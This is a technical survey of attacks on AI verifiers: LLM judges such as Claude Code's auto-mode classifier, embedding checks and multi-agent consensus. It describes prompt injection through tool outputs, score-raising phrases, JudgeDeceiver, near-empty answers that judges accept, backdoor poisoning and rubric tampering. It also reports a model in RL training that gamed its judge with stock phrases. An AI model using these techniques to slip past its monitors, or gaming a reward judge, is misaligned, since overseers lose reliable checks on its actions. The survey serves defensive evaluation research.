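# Language-model verifiers, embedding checks and consensus checks under adaptive attack

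## What is being checked, by whom, and against what attacker

Many systems built on language models check each output before anything acts on it. The output may be an answer to a customer, a verdict on a document, or a tool call, which is the model's request that the surrounding software run a command, send a message or fetch a page. A verifier is any check that decides whether to accept such an output. Often the verifier is another language model, called a judge, which reads the output and scores, compares or approves it. But an attacker may have written the text the judge reads, and that text can mislead it. Two other kinds of verifier use arithmetic. An embedding check uses an encoder to turn texts into vectors (embeddings) that lie close together when the texts mean similar things, then decides based on the distances between the vectors. A consensus check collects several separately produced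 outputs and accepts what they agree on. Whether either could replace the judge depends on what information it receives and who is trying to get past it.

### One tool call and three ways to check it

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses such a check in its "auto mode". An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls. Users previously had to approve Claude Code's risky calls by hand, but in auto mode a second model, the judge, decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder pass without a check. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the judge, whose prompt contains more than twenty block rules. The judge first outputs a single yes or no, and it reasons at length only about the calls it flagged in that first pass. Auto mode has been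 the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads a file that an outsider has planted, and then prepares to send the project's passwords to an unknown web address. The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", and strips out tool outputs because hostile text usually comes in through them. The judge therefore never reads the planted file. It hardly needs to, because a request to fix a test does not authorise sending passwords to a stranger. However, without tool outputs, the judge cannot check where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the judge cannot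 tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

In *SafeHarness* (2026), a security architecture for agents, the judge receives only the tool's name, its arguments and at most 500 characters of context, and must label the call SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE. Calls labelled UNCERTAIN go to a further stage, which checks whether the user's intent or an injected instruction caused the call.

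An embedding check would sit at the same point, after the agent proposes a tool call and before the call runs. It might encode the user's request and a written form of the call, and block the call if the two vectors are too far apart. It would apply no rules and have no information about why the agent made the call. The check would treat two calls alike if the encoder placed them close together, even if they sent the passwords to different addresses.

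A consensus check needs more than one output, so it has to start earlier. The software gives the same task to several agents and lets a call run only if enough of them propose it. It must then decide whether differently worded outputs count as the same, and may again use an embedding to do so. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), each agent returns a verdict, a confidence, a list of evidence, a rationale and a headline claim. The software writes these fields out in a fixed order, with the confidence rounded to two decimals and the evidence identifiers sorted, and embeds only the resulting text, so anything an agent wrote outside those fields is left out of the comparison.

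### Where the attacker stands

The simplest attacker writes the text being checked. This could be a job applicant whose letter a judge ranks, or a hijacked agent whose tool calls the judge reads. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function R = P(X, C), where the model P takes one or more samples X and a context C of instructions, criteria and examples, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice R. This attacker controls X. One of the 45 studies the paper reviews describes a prompt injection (text in a model's input data that is written to act as an instruction) that makes the judge pick the attacker's candidate over the others. Against an embedding check, the same attacker would look for wording that moves the text's vector to the accepted side of the threshold.

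A different attacker writes an input that every model reads, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. The text can manipulate the main model and then the judge, if C includes the same page. Anthropic removes tool outputs from what the judge reads, but the main agent still reads them. This attack is especially a problem for consensus checks because voting helps when the models make their mistakes independently. If five models have all read the same poisoned page, their agreement may be one piece of evidence counted five times.

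The third position is inside the panel, where the attacker controls some of the members, as can happen when they run on different firms' machines. Distributed computing calls such a member Byzantine, meaning that it may behave arbitrarily and collude with others. Classical protocols tolerate f Byzantine members only if there are at least 3f + 1 members in total, and that guarantee applies to deterministic programs. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) gave language-model agents the much looser task of agreeing on a number in which none of them had a stake, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make their success rate collapse.

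If agents fail to agree, a verifier can block the output. It is worse if they select an attacker's answer, as happened in an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025). Some agents wrote answers and others scored them, and once the number of Byzantine scorers passed a certain point, the system chose a Byzantine agent's answer. A signature on the result would not reveal this. In the experiments of *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, the agents picked in the selection step also sign the outcome, including any Byzantine ones.

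### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and access

A static attack is fixed before the defence is known, and is typically an item in a published collection that testers replay. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence in use. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them to break most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

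Anthropic commissioned a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. Even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts, so the verifier had almost nothing to stop and the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

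Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, ran a harder test. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld. Both rates come from the same attacks, so an attacker who develops new ones against the strengthened judge may evade it more than 7% of the time.

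How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- With the **weights**, the attacker can compute gradients, that is, work out which changes to a text would most lower the verifier's suspicion. An embedding check built on a public encoder concedes this much from the start.
- With **scores**, the attacker has no view inside the model but gets a number back for every query, and so learns whether a rejected text came closer than the last one. The judge that OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents, another check on tool calls, returns a confidence between 0 and 1 together with the threshold. A service that passed this record on to its users would be giving them score access.
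- With **outputs only**, the attacker learns just the final text or the bare decision. Search is slower, though still possible.

When Claude Code's judge refuses an action, it also gives the agent a reason and invites it to find a safer route, so the agent learns slightly more than the decision itself. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and turns to the human. Anthropic describes this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying, and it also caps how many attempts a hijacked agent gets.

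An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of its design. An attacker may know a judge's full prompt and still see only its yes-or-no answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the system: white-box attacks assume full knowledge, black-box attacks assume little or none, and grey-box attacks fall in between. It classes adaptive attacks as white-box because they assume the attacker knows the protections.

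Security practice assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. This rule is especially important for verifiers. Anthropic, for example, ships the same fixed prompt template to every user, and one command prints the default rules. A judge also has no small secret that can be replaced if it leaks, as a cipher's key can. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has ample computing power too, and they do not consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

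Few systems may ever face this worst case. NIST calls the white-box assumptions very strong and black-box attacks the most practical kind. A static test is useful for measuring resistance to people who copy known attacks, but it doesn't estimate resistance to someone who keeps trying.

### What further attempts add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defender model has a task, an attacker model writes part of the defender's input, and a program tests the defender's output for a forbidden result. In several scenarios the defender does a verifier's work, such as reviewing code, assessing a supplier or deciding whether to accept a conference paper. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies and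 the scoring program's feedback, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the aim, and here an attempt is a whole battle. Jain and colleagues scored the same battles at several cut-offs:

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
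|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the opening round would have passed all three models as nearly immune. The rates were still climbing at round 15, a limit that the team chose to save computing. (In their conference abstract Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

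Some of the rise in the success rate could come from repetition alone. At the pooled first-round rate of 3 successes in 945, 15 independent tries would produce at least one success about 4.7% of the time, while attackers succeeded in 11.4% of all battles. That estimate rests on only three successes, so a control experiment gives better evidence. On three scenarios, attackers who could read their own past attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same 15 tries but no such record won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins were approvals of code that the attacker had already repaired, which arguably should not count, but the remaining 11 wins against none still show that the attackers were learning from the replies.

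Successful attacks were largely specific to the model they were found against. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences unchanged. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, and in 11.8% against the other two models. Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences found against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those found against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A collection of attacks that succeeded elsewhere, like the one behind the 720 attempts on auto mode, can therefore miss most of the attacks that an attacker would find by working on the target itself.

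With the attacker's instructions held fixed, a defender that remembered earlier rounds lost 17 of 54 battles, while one without memory lost 31 of 54. A judge that receives a single call and 500 characters of context is close to the defender without memory.

The averages hide differences between scenarios. In the scenario where the attacker forges new reviewer scores for a rejected paper, a follow-up with 60 battles per defender found that the attack succeeded 47 times against Gemini and never against Opus. In one where the defender holds an earlier user's password, Opus leaked it 38 times and Gemini 12. Most of the original cells contain only five battles. The count of successes also depends on the scoring program. A broader search of the outputs for forbidden text raises the total from 108 to 152, partly because it includes cases where the defender repeated something the attacker had supplied.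 An attacking model that refuses to write certain attacks cannot test them, so human attackers could do better.

### Counting false alarms

A verifier that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate needs to be read alongside the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs the verifier rejects. Most verifiers produce a suspicion score and reject outputs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks. AUROC summarizes the score's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the verifier ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless output, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

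A verifier can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing at a low false-positive rate. On its test set of 500 harmless and 500 misaligned agent traces, OpenAI reports an AUROC of 0.943 for the small model gpt-4.1-nano, but a detection rate of zero when false positives are capped at 1%. At 80% detection, 98.2% of the model's alarms are correct, which means roughly 400 true alarms and seven false ones. Seven of 500 harmless traces is 1.4%, already over the limit. The model probably gives its top score to a large group of traces that includes those few harmless ones, so no threshold can separate them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates the quality of a ranking separately from the decision to allow or block. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at 1% false positives because a deployed detector screens far more harmless tool outputs than injected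 ones. It sets that threshold on the same harmless texts it then evaluates, which, as the paper notes, favours the detectors.

Rarity is what makes small error rates expensive. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is an attack, and a verifier detects 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 80. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 harmless outputs, or 4,995. Of its 5,075 alarms, only 80 are real, about 1.6%. In general, with attacks making up a share p of outputs, a detection rate d and a false positive rate a,

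share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

On a test set that is half attacks, 94% of the same verifier's alarms would be correct. With 1 attack per 1,000 cases, it would need a false positive rate of 0.08% for even half its alarms to be correct. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

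The two stages in Anthropic's auto mode are meant to reduce false positives. On 10,000 real tool calls, the quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full sequence wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions. If 1 call in 1,000 were bad, about 17% of the full sequence's alarms would be real. False positives also accumulate over a long task. If a task involves 20 checked calls and the errors are independent, a checker with a 5% false-positive rate interrupts 64% of harmless tasks, and one with a 0.4% rate interrupts 8%.

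An adaptive attacker worsens the ratio of false alarms to real ones by lowering the detection rate. Harmless traffic doesn't change, so the number of false alarms stays the same. If the verifier in the example catches 20% of attacks instead of 80%, it still raises 4,995 false alarms but only 20 real ones.

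## Language-model judges and how they are deceived

A judge call begins with a template, which is a fixed prompt with gaps in it. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified six kinds of component in nine widely used templates. A template may give the model a role (such as impartial evaluator), tell it to score or compare, list the criteria (known as a rubric), ask it to work out its own answer first, ask for an explanation, and specify the format of the verdict. All nine templates tell the judge to score or compare, but only five list criteria and only one asks for the judge's own answer.

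Software then fills the gaps with the task, the candidate text and sometimes a correct reference answer. The model reads all of this as one sequence and writes a verdict, from which the software extracts a number or a yes or no. Some systems run the judge several times and combine the results. Others look at the probability the model gives to each possible score and compute the expected score,

s = Σ k · P(k | x, C),

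where k runs over the allowed scores, x is the candidate text and C is the rest of the prompt. This turns a flat 4 into something like 3.73, so it can separate texts that would otherwise tie. It also gives an attacker with score access a finer signal.

### Scoring, comparing and matching

In absolute scoring, the judge rates one text at a time, and a verifier can accept every text above a threshold. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two candidates and picks the better one. Judges tend to favour a position on the page, so careful systems ask twice, with the order swapped, and average the results:

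p(i beats j) = ½ [F(i, j) + 1 − F(j, i)],

where F is the probability that the judge prefers whichever text comes first. Comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls for N texts. Sixteen summaries need 240 calls, whereas absolute scoring needs 16.

In reference-based checking, the judge receives a question, a correct answer and the candidate's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. This seems the easiest of these judging tasks because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the judge decides that the answers agree.

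A judge usually has no rival call or reference answer to compare a proposed tool call with, so it has to score or approve the call in isolation. Attackers have had the most success against judges that work this way.

### Instructions and evidence in the same prompt

The model receives the template and the candidate text as one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer which words are the operator's instructions. Instructions in the candidate text can cause it to get this wrong. Many templates use markers to show where the candidate text begins and ends. These markers gave no protection in Li and colleagues' tests on translation, where attacks succeeded 1.4 percentage points more often with them than without.

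Judges also respond to surface signs of quality, such as a confident self-assessment or the opening of what looks like a careful solution. An attacker can exploit these without giving the judge any instructions. A detector for injected instructions would miss such an attack, and separating instructions from data more cleanly would solve only part of the problem.

### Short phrases that raise any score

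Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, ran what they describe as the first study of adversarial attacks on general-purpose judges. They looked for a phrase of a few words that would raise the score of any text it was attached to. Since a real attacker may have no access to the judge, they used FlanT5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, as a surrogate for the search, and then tried the phrases on other models. The search used only 40 summaries and 24 dialogue replies.

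Four words were enough to push the surrogate's absolute scores close to the maximum of 5. The average overall score rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue replies, and an attacked text ranked first among its rivals almost every time. Under pairwise comparison, the best phrases raised an attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparison is harder to attack because the phrase has to work against any rival text, whereas in absolute scoring it only has to move the input into an odd region where the model happens to give high marks.

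The phrases also worked on judges not used in the search, though unevenly. Nearly all of the judges, including GPT-3.5, were very susceptible when rating how well a reply continued a dialogue. Transfer was less reliable for summaries, and the more capable models were less susceptible when rating overall quality. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the shorter phrases, possibly because the longer ones had begun to overfit the surrogate.

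Raina and colleagues recommended pairwise comparison as a defence, but they had attacked pairwise judging only on the surrogate and with a simple search. JudgeDeceiver, a stronger attack from the same year, uses gradients to optimise the injected text against judges that choose among several candidates. According to the review by Al Masoud and colleagues, it succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases. Comparison therefore makes attacks harder but does not stop an attacker with enough access and computing power.

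Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, which should be high for a string of oddly chosen words. On test sets that were half attacks, the detector reached F1 scores of roughly 0.70 to 0.82, where flagging every text would score 0.67. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.) The published precision and recall imply a false positive rate between 23% and 85% at these settings. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could also search for phrases that both raise the judge's score and read naturally.

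### Fifteen attacks on thirteen judges

Earlier papers had each tested a few attacks in their own way, which made the results hard to compare. Li and colleagues built a common test framework, RobustJudge. The revised version of their paper covers fifteen attacks, eight defences and thirteen judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on eight tasks ranging from translation to mathematics. The attacker may put anything into the submitted response but cannot change the judge's prompt or see the competing response. Eight of the attacks were written by hand, and the other seven use some form of automated search.

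The most successful attack, Combined Attack, joins several hand-written tricks in one text. It ranked first against all four judges in the main comparison on translation, with an attack success rate of 94.6% under absolute scoring and 51.1% under pairwise comparison. The attacks that used gradients or searched through the vocabulary did much worse. However, Li and colleagues capped the number of search steps to limit computation, so these results are weak evidence of what an attacker with more computing power could achieve. JudgeDeceiver's success rates suggest that such an attacker could do much better.

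Both of these success rates depend on unusual definitions. Under absolute scoring, Li and colleagues measure how much an attack changes the quality of the text, using an automatic metric that compares it with a reference. They count the attack as a success if the judge's score rises more, or falls less, than the measured quality. An attack that damages a text and leaves its score unchanged therefore succeeds. This reasonably tests whether a judge tracks quality, but a verifier's operator needs to know whether the bad text passed the threshold. In the first version of the paper, one attack had a success rate of 93% even though the judge's scores fell by about a point out of ten on average, because the measured quality fell much further.

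For pairwise comparison, an attack succeeds whenever the judge fails to choose the reference response, averaged over both orders. If a judge always picked the first response, attacks would succeed half the time. The 51.1% therefore means that the judges were about as accurate as random guessing under Combined Attack, and some of their errors might have happened without any attack.

Attack success depended heavily on the task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, pairwise attacks succeeded 74.0% of the time on summaries of code and 69.6% on summaries of ordinary text, but only about 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual recall. A summary can be good in many ways, so a misleading cue can sway the judge more easily than it can on a question with one right answer. The choice of judge could matter just as much. On mathematics, the average success rate was 6.8% against Qwen2.5-7B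 and 60.0% against Mistral-7B, two open models of about the same size.

Training a model specifically to judge helped to a limited extent. In the first version of the paper, attacks succeeded 69.0% of the time against JudgeLM-13B, a small open model trained for judging, and 71.3% of the time against GPT-4o, which is larger and much more widely used.

### The effect of the template

Changing only the prompt template could make a judge much easier to deceive. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues tested an attack in which the submitted text pretends that the evaluation is already over. Against Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time with a short, plain template and 96.3% with the Arena-Hard template, which contains all six components. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 6.7% of the time with the plain template and 73.3% with one from Google. The plainer template was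 more robust in both cases, so a longer list of instructions is not a safeguard in itself.

Li and colleagues then searched for a better template by changing one component at a time and keeping whatever lowered the attack's success rate. They searched using one judge, OpenChat-3.5, one attack and one language pair. The resulting template also worked on five other language pairs, two other attacks and other judges, and it cut the success rate against Mistral-7B from 96.3% to 14.2%. An operator could copy this improvement with little effort, but the attacks had not been adapted to the new template. The large changes also show that the success rate depends on both the model and the template, so an operator who rewrites the prompt would have to measure it again.

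### What the defences cost

Li and colleagues measured each defence by how many attacks still succeeded and how well the judge still handled harmless texts. For the three filters, the second measure is the share of harmless texts accepted. For the other defences, it is how closely the judge's scores matched its original ones. The results are for translation, where about 60% of attacks succeeded without a defence.

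| Defence | Attacks still succeeding | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity filter on short windows | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity filter on the whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Structured prompt with reserved markers removed | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Markers around the candidate text | 61.1% | 93.4% |
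| Warning in the judge's instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Reminder of the task before and after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The three simplest changes to the prompt had no measurable effect. The structured prompt lowered attack success by 6.5 points, from a somewhat higher baseline. The defences that stopped attacks also made ordinary judging worse. The second language model best balanced stopping attacks against preserving ordinary judging, and it needs one extra call per text. However, it rejected a third of the harmless translations, and this share varied widely between language pairs.

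Li and colleagues calculate a risk score by averaging the percentage of attacks that succeed and the percentage of normal function lost. The language-model detector has the lowest score of the eight, at 30.3. By the same formula, having no defence would score about 29.9, since it loses no normal function and lets through 59.7% of attacks. The equal weights are arbitrary. An operator who fears even a single successful attack would give more weight to attack success, but where attacks are rare, as in most real traffic, lost function would count for more.

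The averages also hide the attacks that matter most. In the first version of the paper, splitting words into unusual pieces cut the success rates of twelve of the fifteen attacks to below 7% and the average to 16.7%, but Combined Attack still succeeded every time. An attacker who could try more than one method would soon find it.

Li and colleagues state that none of their attackers knew about the defence. The search-based attacks adapted to the judge but not to the filter in front of it, so they are static tests of the defences. An attacker who knows the filter can still use any attack written without that knowledge, so the figures in the table are closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of what such an attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences show how large the gap between static and adaptive results can be.

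The last test in RobustJudge was on Alibaba's commercial product PAI-Judge. Seven simple attacks, including Combined Attack, all left a worthless answer with an overall score of 2.0. Li and colleagues then took a text that an attacking model had refined by repeated rewriting and added a long, irrelevant ending, which raised the score to 8.0. The long ending had no effect on its own. A stronger version, PAI-Judge-Plus, was harder to fool, but its scores also rose once the ending approached 2,000 characters. The published example is a single text, so it shows that the judge could be fooled but gives no success rate. In this part of the study, the testers behaved most like adaptive attackers, because they changed the attack after the standard ones had failed. They reported the weakness to Alibaba before publishing.

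### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a different weakness by accident. They were training a model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B as a reference-based judge, when the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge kept accepting these phrases even though it had been given the correct answers. The training process had optimised against the judge, as an adaptive attacker would.

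Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten answers that each contained only a blank space, a single punctuation mark or a short solution opener in one of several languages. They call the share of these answers accepted the false positive rate, because the judge wrongly accepts them. For a verifier, this share is the attack success rate, and it measures the opposite error from wrongly rejecting a harmless output.

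The table gives the average acceptance rate, the highest rate for any one answer on any one question set, and two measures of ordinary judging. One is agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The other is accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of how accurately judges compare answers with references.

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate | Agreement with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
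|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported | 85.3% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported | 88.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |
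| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to its robustness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted about two thirds of the near-empty answers. The agreement test consisted of a model's genuine attempts to solve the problems, so an operator who chose a judge by its score on such a test would not have seen this weakness.

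Failure rates also varied in ways that would be hard to predict. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1% of the near-empty answers on a broad set of general questions but 28.2% on olympiad-level mathematics. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% on the olympiad problems and 17.6% on primary-school arithmetic. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance was lowest for the smallest model, which could barely judge at all. It rose with size at first, fell at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again for the largest models.

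Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five runs lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, which left only the reference and the candidate's answer, worked far better in mathematics. On primary-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question starts solving the problem and then approves its own solution. Removing the question is less useful outside mathematics, where many answers make no sense without it. On one general set, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

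### Retraining a judge against a known trick

Zhao and colleagues' more lasting remedy was to retrain the judge. They added 20,000 new examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. Each new example contained only the first sentence of a worked solution and was labelled as wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined set to produce the two Master-RM judges. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples, so the judges did not reach their near-zero acceptance rates by memorising them.

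Multi-sub RM is a useful comparison because it also started from Qwen2.5-7B but trained only on the original 160,000 examples. That training cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Ordinary training as a judge therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The 20,000 extra examples mainly removed the worst remaining cases, lowering the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Qwen2.5-72B, which had rewarded the stock phrases, labelled the original set. The smaller model did not learn this weakness from the labels, probably because the set consisted of full attempts at answers.

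Master-RM-7B's robustness did not make it a worse judge. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, and its accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard was about two points higher. The human comparison is fairly small, covering 500 answers that the researchers graded themselves.

These are strong results against a static attack. The ten answers were fixed in advance and had worked on other judges, so the results do not show what someone could find by searching for weaknesses in Master-RM itself. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases with embeddings close to those of the known ones, and one of the phrases they found got past GPT-4o 16.1% of the time on primary-school arithmetic. They also note that Master-RM's training covers phrases that open a solution but not those that typically come near the end, such as a remark that the result has been double-checked.

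### Instructions in the submitted text

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested four attacks that, unlike near-empty answers, contain instructions. They used five judges and four tasks, with 50 prompts for each condition, and counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. The most effective attack, which repeatedly revises its text using the judge's feedback, succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest judges in the study, it succeeded 45.7% and 42.9% of the time.

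The headline figure is for one attack on one model, and it is less alarming for a verifier because a change in the score need not change the decision. The same attack changed Gemma-3-4B's verdict in only 35.6% of cases. The study also includes attackers who can alter the judge's own prompt, which is already a security breach. Across all models and tasks, this attack succeeded 68.5% of the time when placed in the judge's prompt and 53.2% of the time when placed in the submitted text. As in RobustJudge, tasks that depend on preference were easier to manipulate than technical ones, with success rates of 68.7% on a test of human preferences and 51.8% on code review.

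A plain instruction to award a high score succeeded 66.7% of the time on Gemma-3-4B and about 30% of the time on Claude 3 Opus. On every model tested, it succeeded more often than a more elaborate attack, modelled on the winning entry in a public competition, that puts a string of rare words before the instruction. Attacks transferred between open models in 50% to 63% of cases, but from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in at most 35%.

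The feedback-driven attack evaded each of Maloyan and Namiot's three filters between 58% and 68% of the time, and all three together 42.1% of the time. A committee of seven different models worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to 19.3%.

The precision of these numbers is doubtful. Each rate for a model rests on 200 trials, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points around 73.8%, but the paper reports 4.9. For some of the lower rates, the reported margin is only half what 200 trials would give. Rates from 200 trials also move in steps of half a point, so 73.8% cannot be a simple count of successes. The two proprietary models are far enough ahead of the open ones that the broad pattern holds despite these problems, but differences of a few points between attacks may not.

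### Tampering with the judge beforehand

These attacks leave the judge unchanged. Al Masoud and colleagues also review two that alter it before it is used. In one, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the judge gives high marks to any text with a hidden trigger. Corrupting 1% of the data tripled the attacker's score. Anyone who can publish text that a developer later collects can mount this attack, although it is more effective if the attacker can also set the labels.

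The other attack changes only the rubric. Small edits to its wording lowered a judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on questions about harmfulness, while the judge's performance on the validation benchmark stayed about the same. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics as better written than the originals. Careful reading therefore can't rule out tampering, and an operator would need both to control who can edit the rubric and to test it on the cases the judge will face.

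There is still little research on such attacks. Of the 45 studies that Al Masoud and colleagues selected, only eight test attacks on a judge, and most of the others use one to evaluate something else. Their selection may have missed some work because they included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

### What judges do well

The main reason to use a judge despite its weaknesses is that it can interpret a text in context. It can tell that "the refund was not approved" reverses "the refund was approved", detect that a condition has not been met, and assess whether a user's request covers the action an agent proposes. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on the standard version of VerifyBench, o1, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o were right 94% to 96% of the time, while a rule-based program that compares mathematical answers was right 67% of the time. On the harder version,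 the program scored 76%, below the best judges but above several of the smaller ones. The program has one clear advantage in that it cannot match a blank answer to the reference.

Better judges also resist known attacks better. Maloyan and Namiot's attacks succeeded much less often against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus than against the open models. PAI-Judge withstood the standard attacks, and training on 20,000 well-chosen examples almost stopped Master-RM from accepting near-empty answers. All of these gains are against attacks that existed before the judge was tested, and none of the studies shows a judge withstanding an attacker who knows its defences and keeps searching for a way past them.

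The evidence is also ageing. The newest judge in these studies is GPT-5, from 2025, and much of the detailed testing used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues' benchmark is closer to current practice because it uses newer models and an adaptive attacker. Its attack success rates were 8% to 17% after 15 rounds and still rising. These are far below the rates for the small open judges, but only some of the benchmark's scenarios involve a verifier's work.

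## Embedding similarity checks and how they are deceived

Many attacks on language-model judges work because a judge may follow instructions in the text it is evaluating. An embedding check only does arithmetic on the text's vector, so it handles an instruction to approve the text like any other sentence. However, many harmful changes to a text hardly move its vector, so an attacker can make them and still pass the check.

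### From text to decision

The encoder is a neural network that maps a text x to a vector e(x) with hundreds or thousands of components. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number.

The verifier then needs something to compare the new vector with. In a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, the documents themselves can serve. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, scores a response r by

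S = 1 − max cos(e(r), e(d)),

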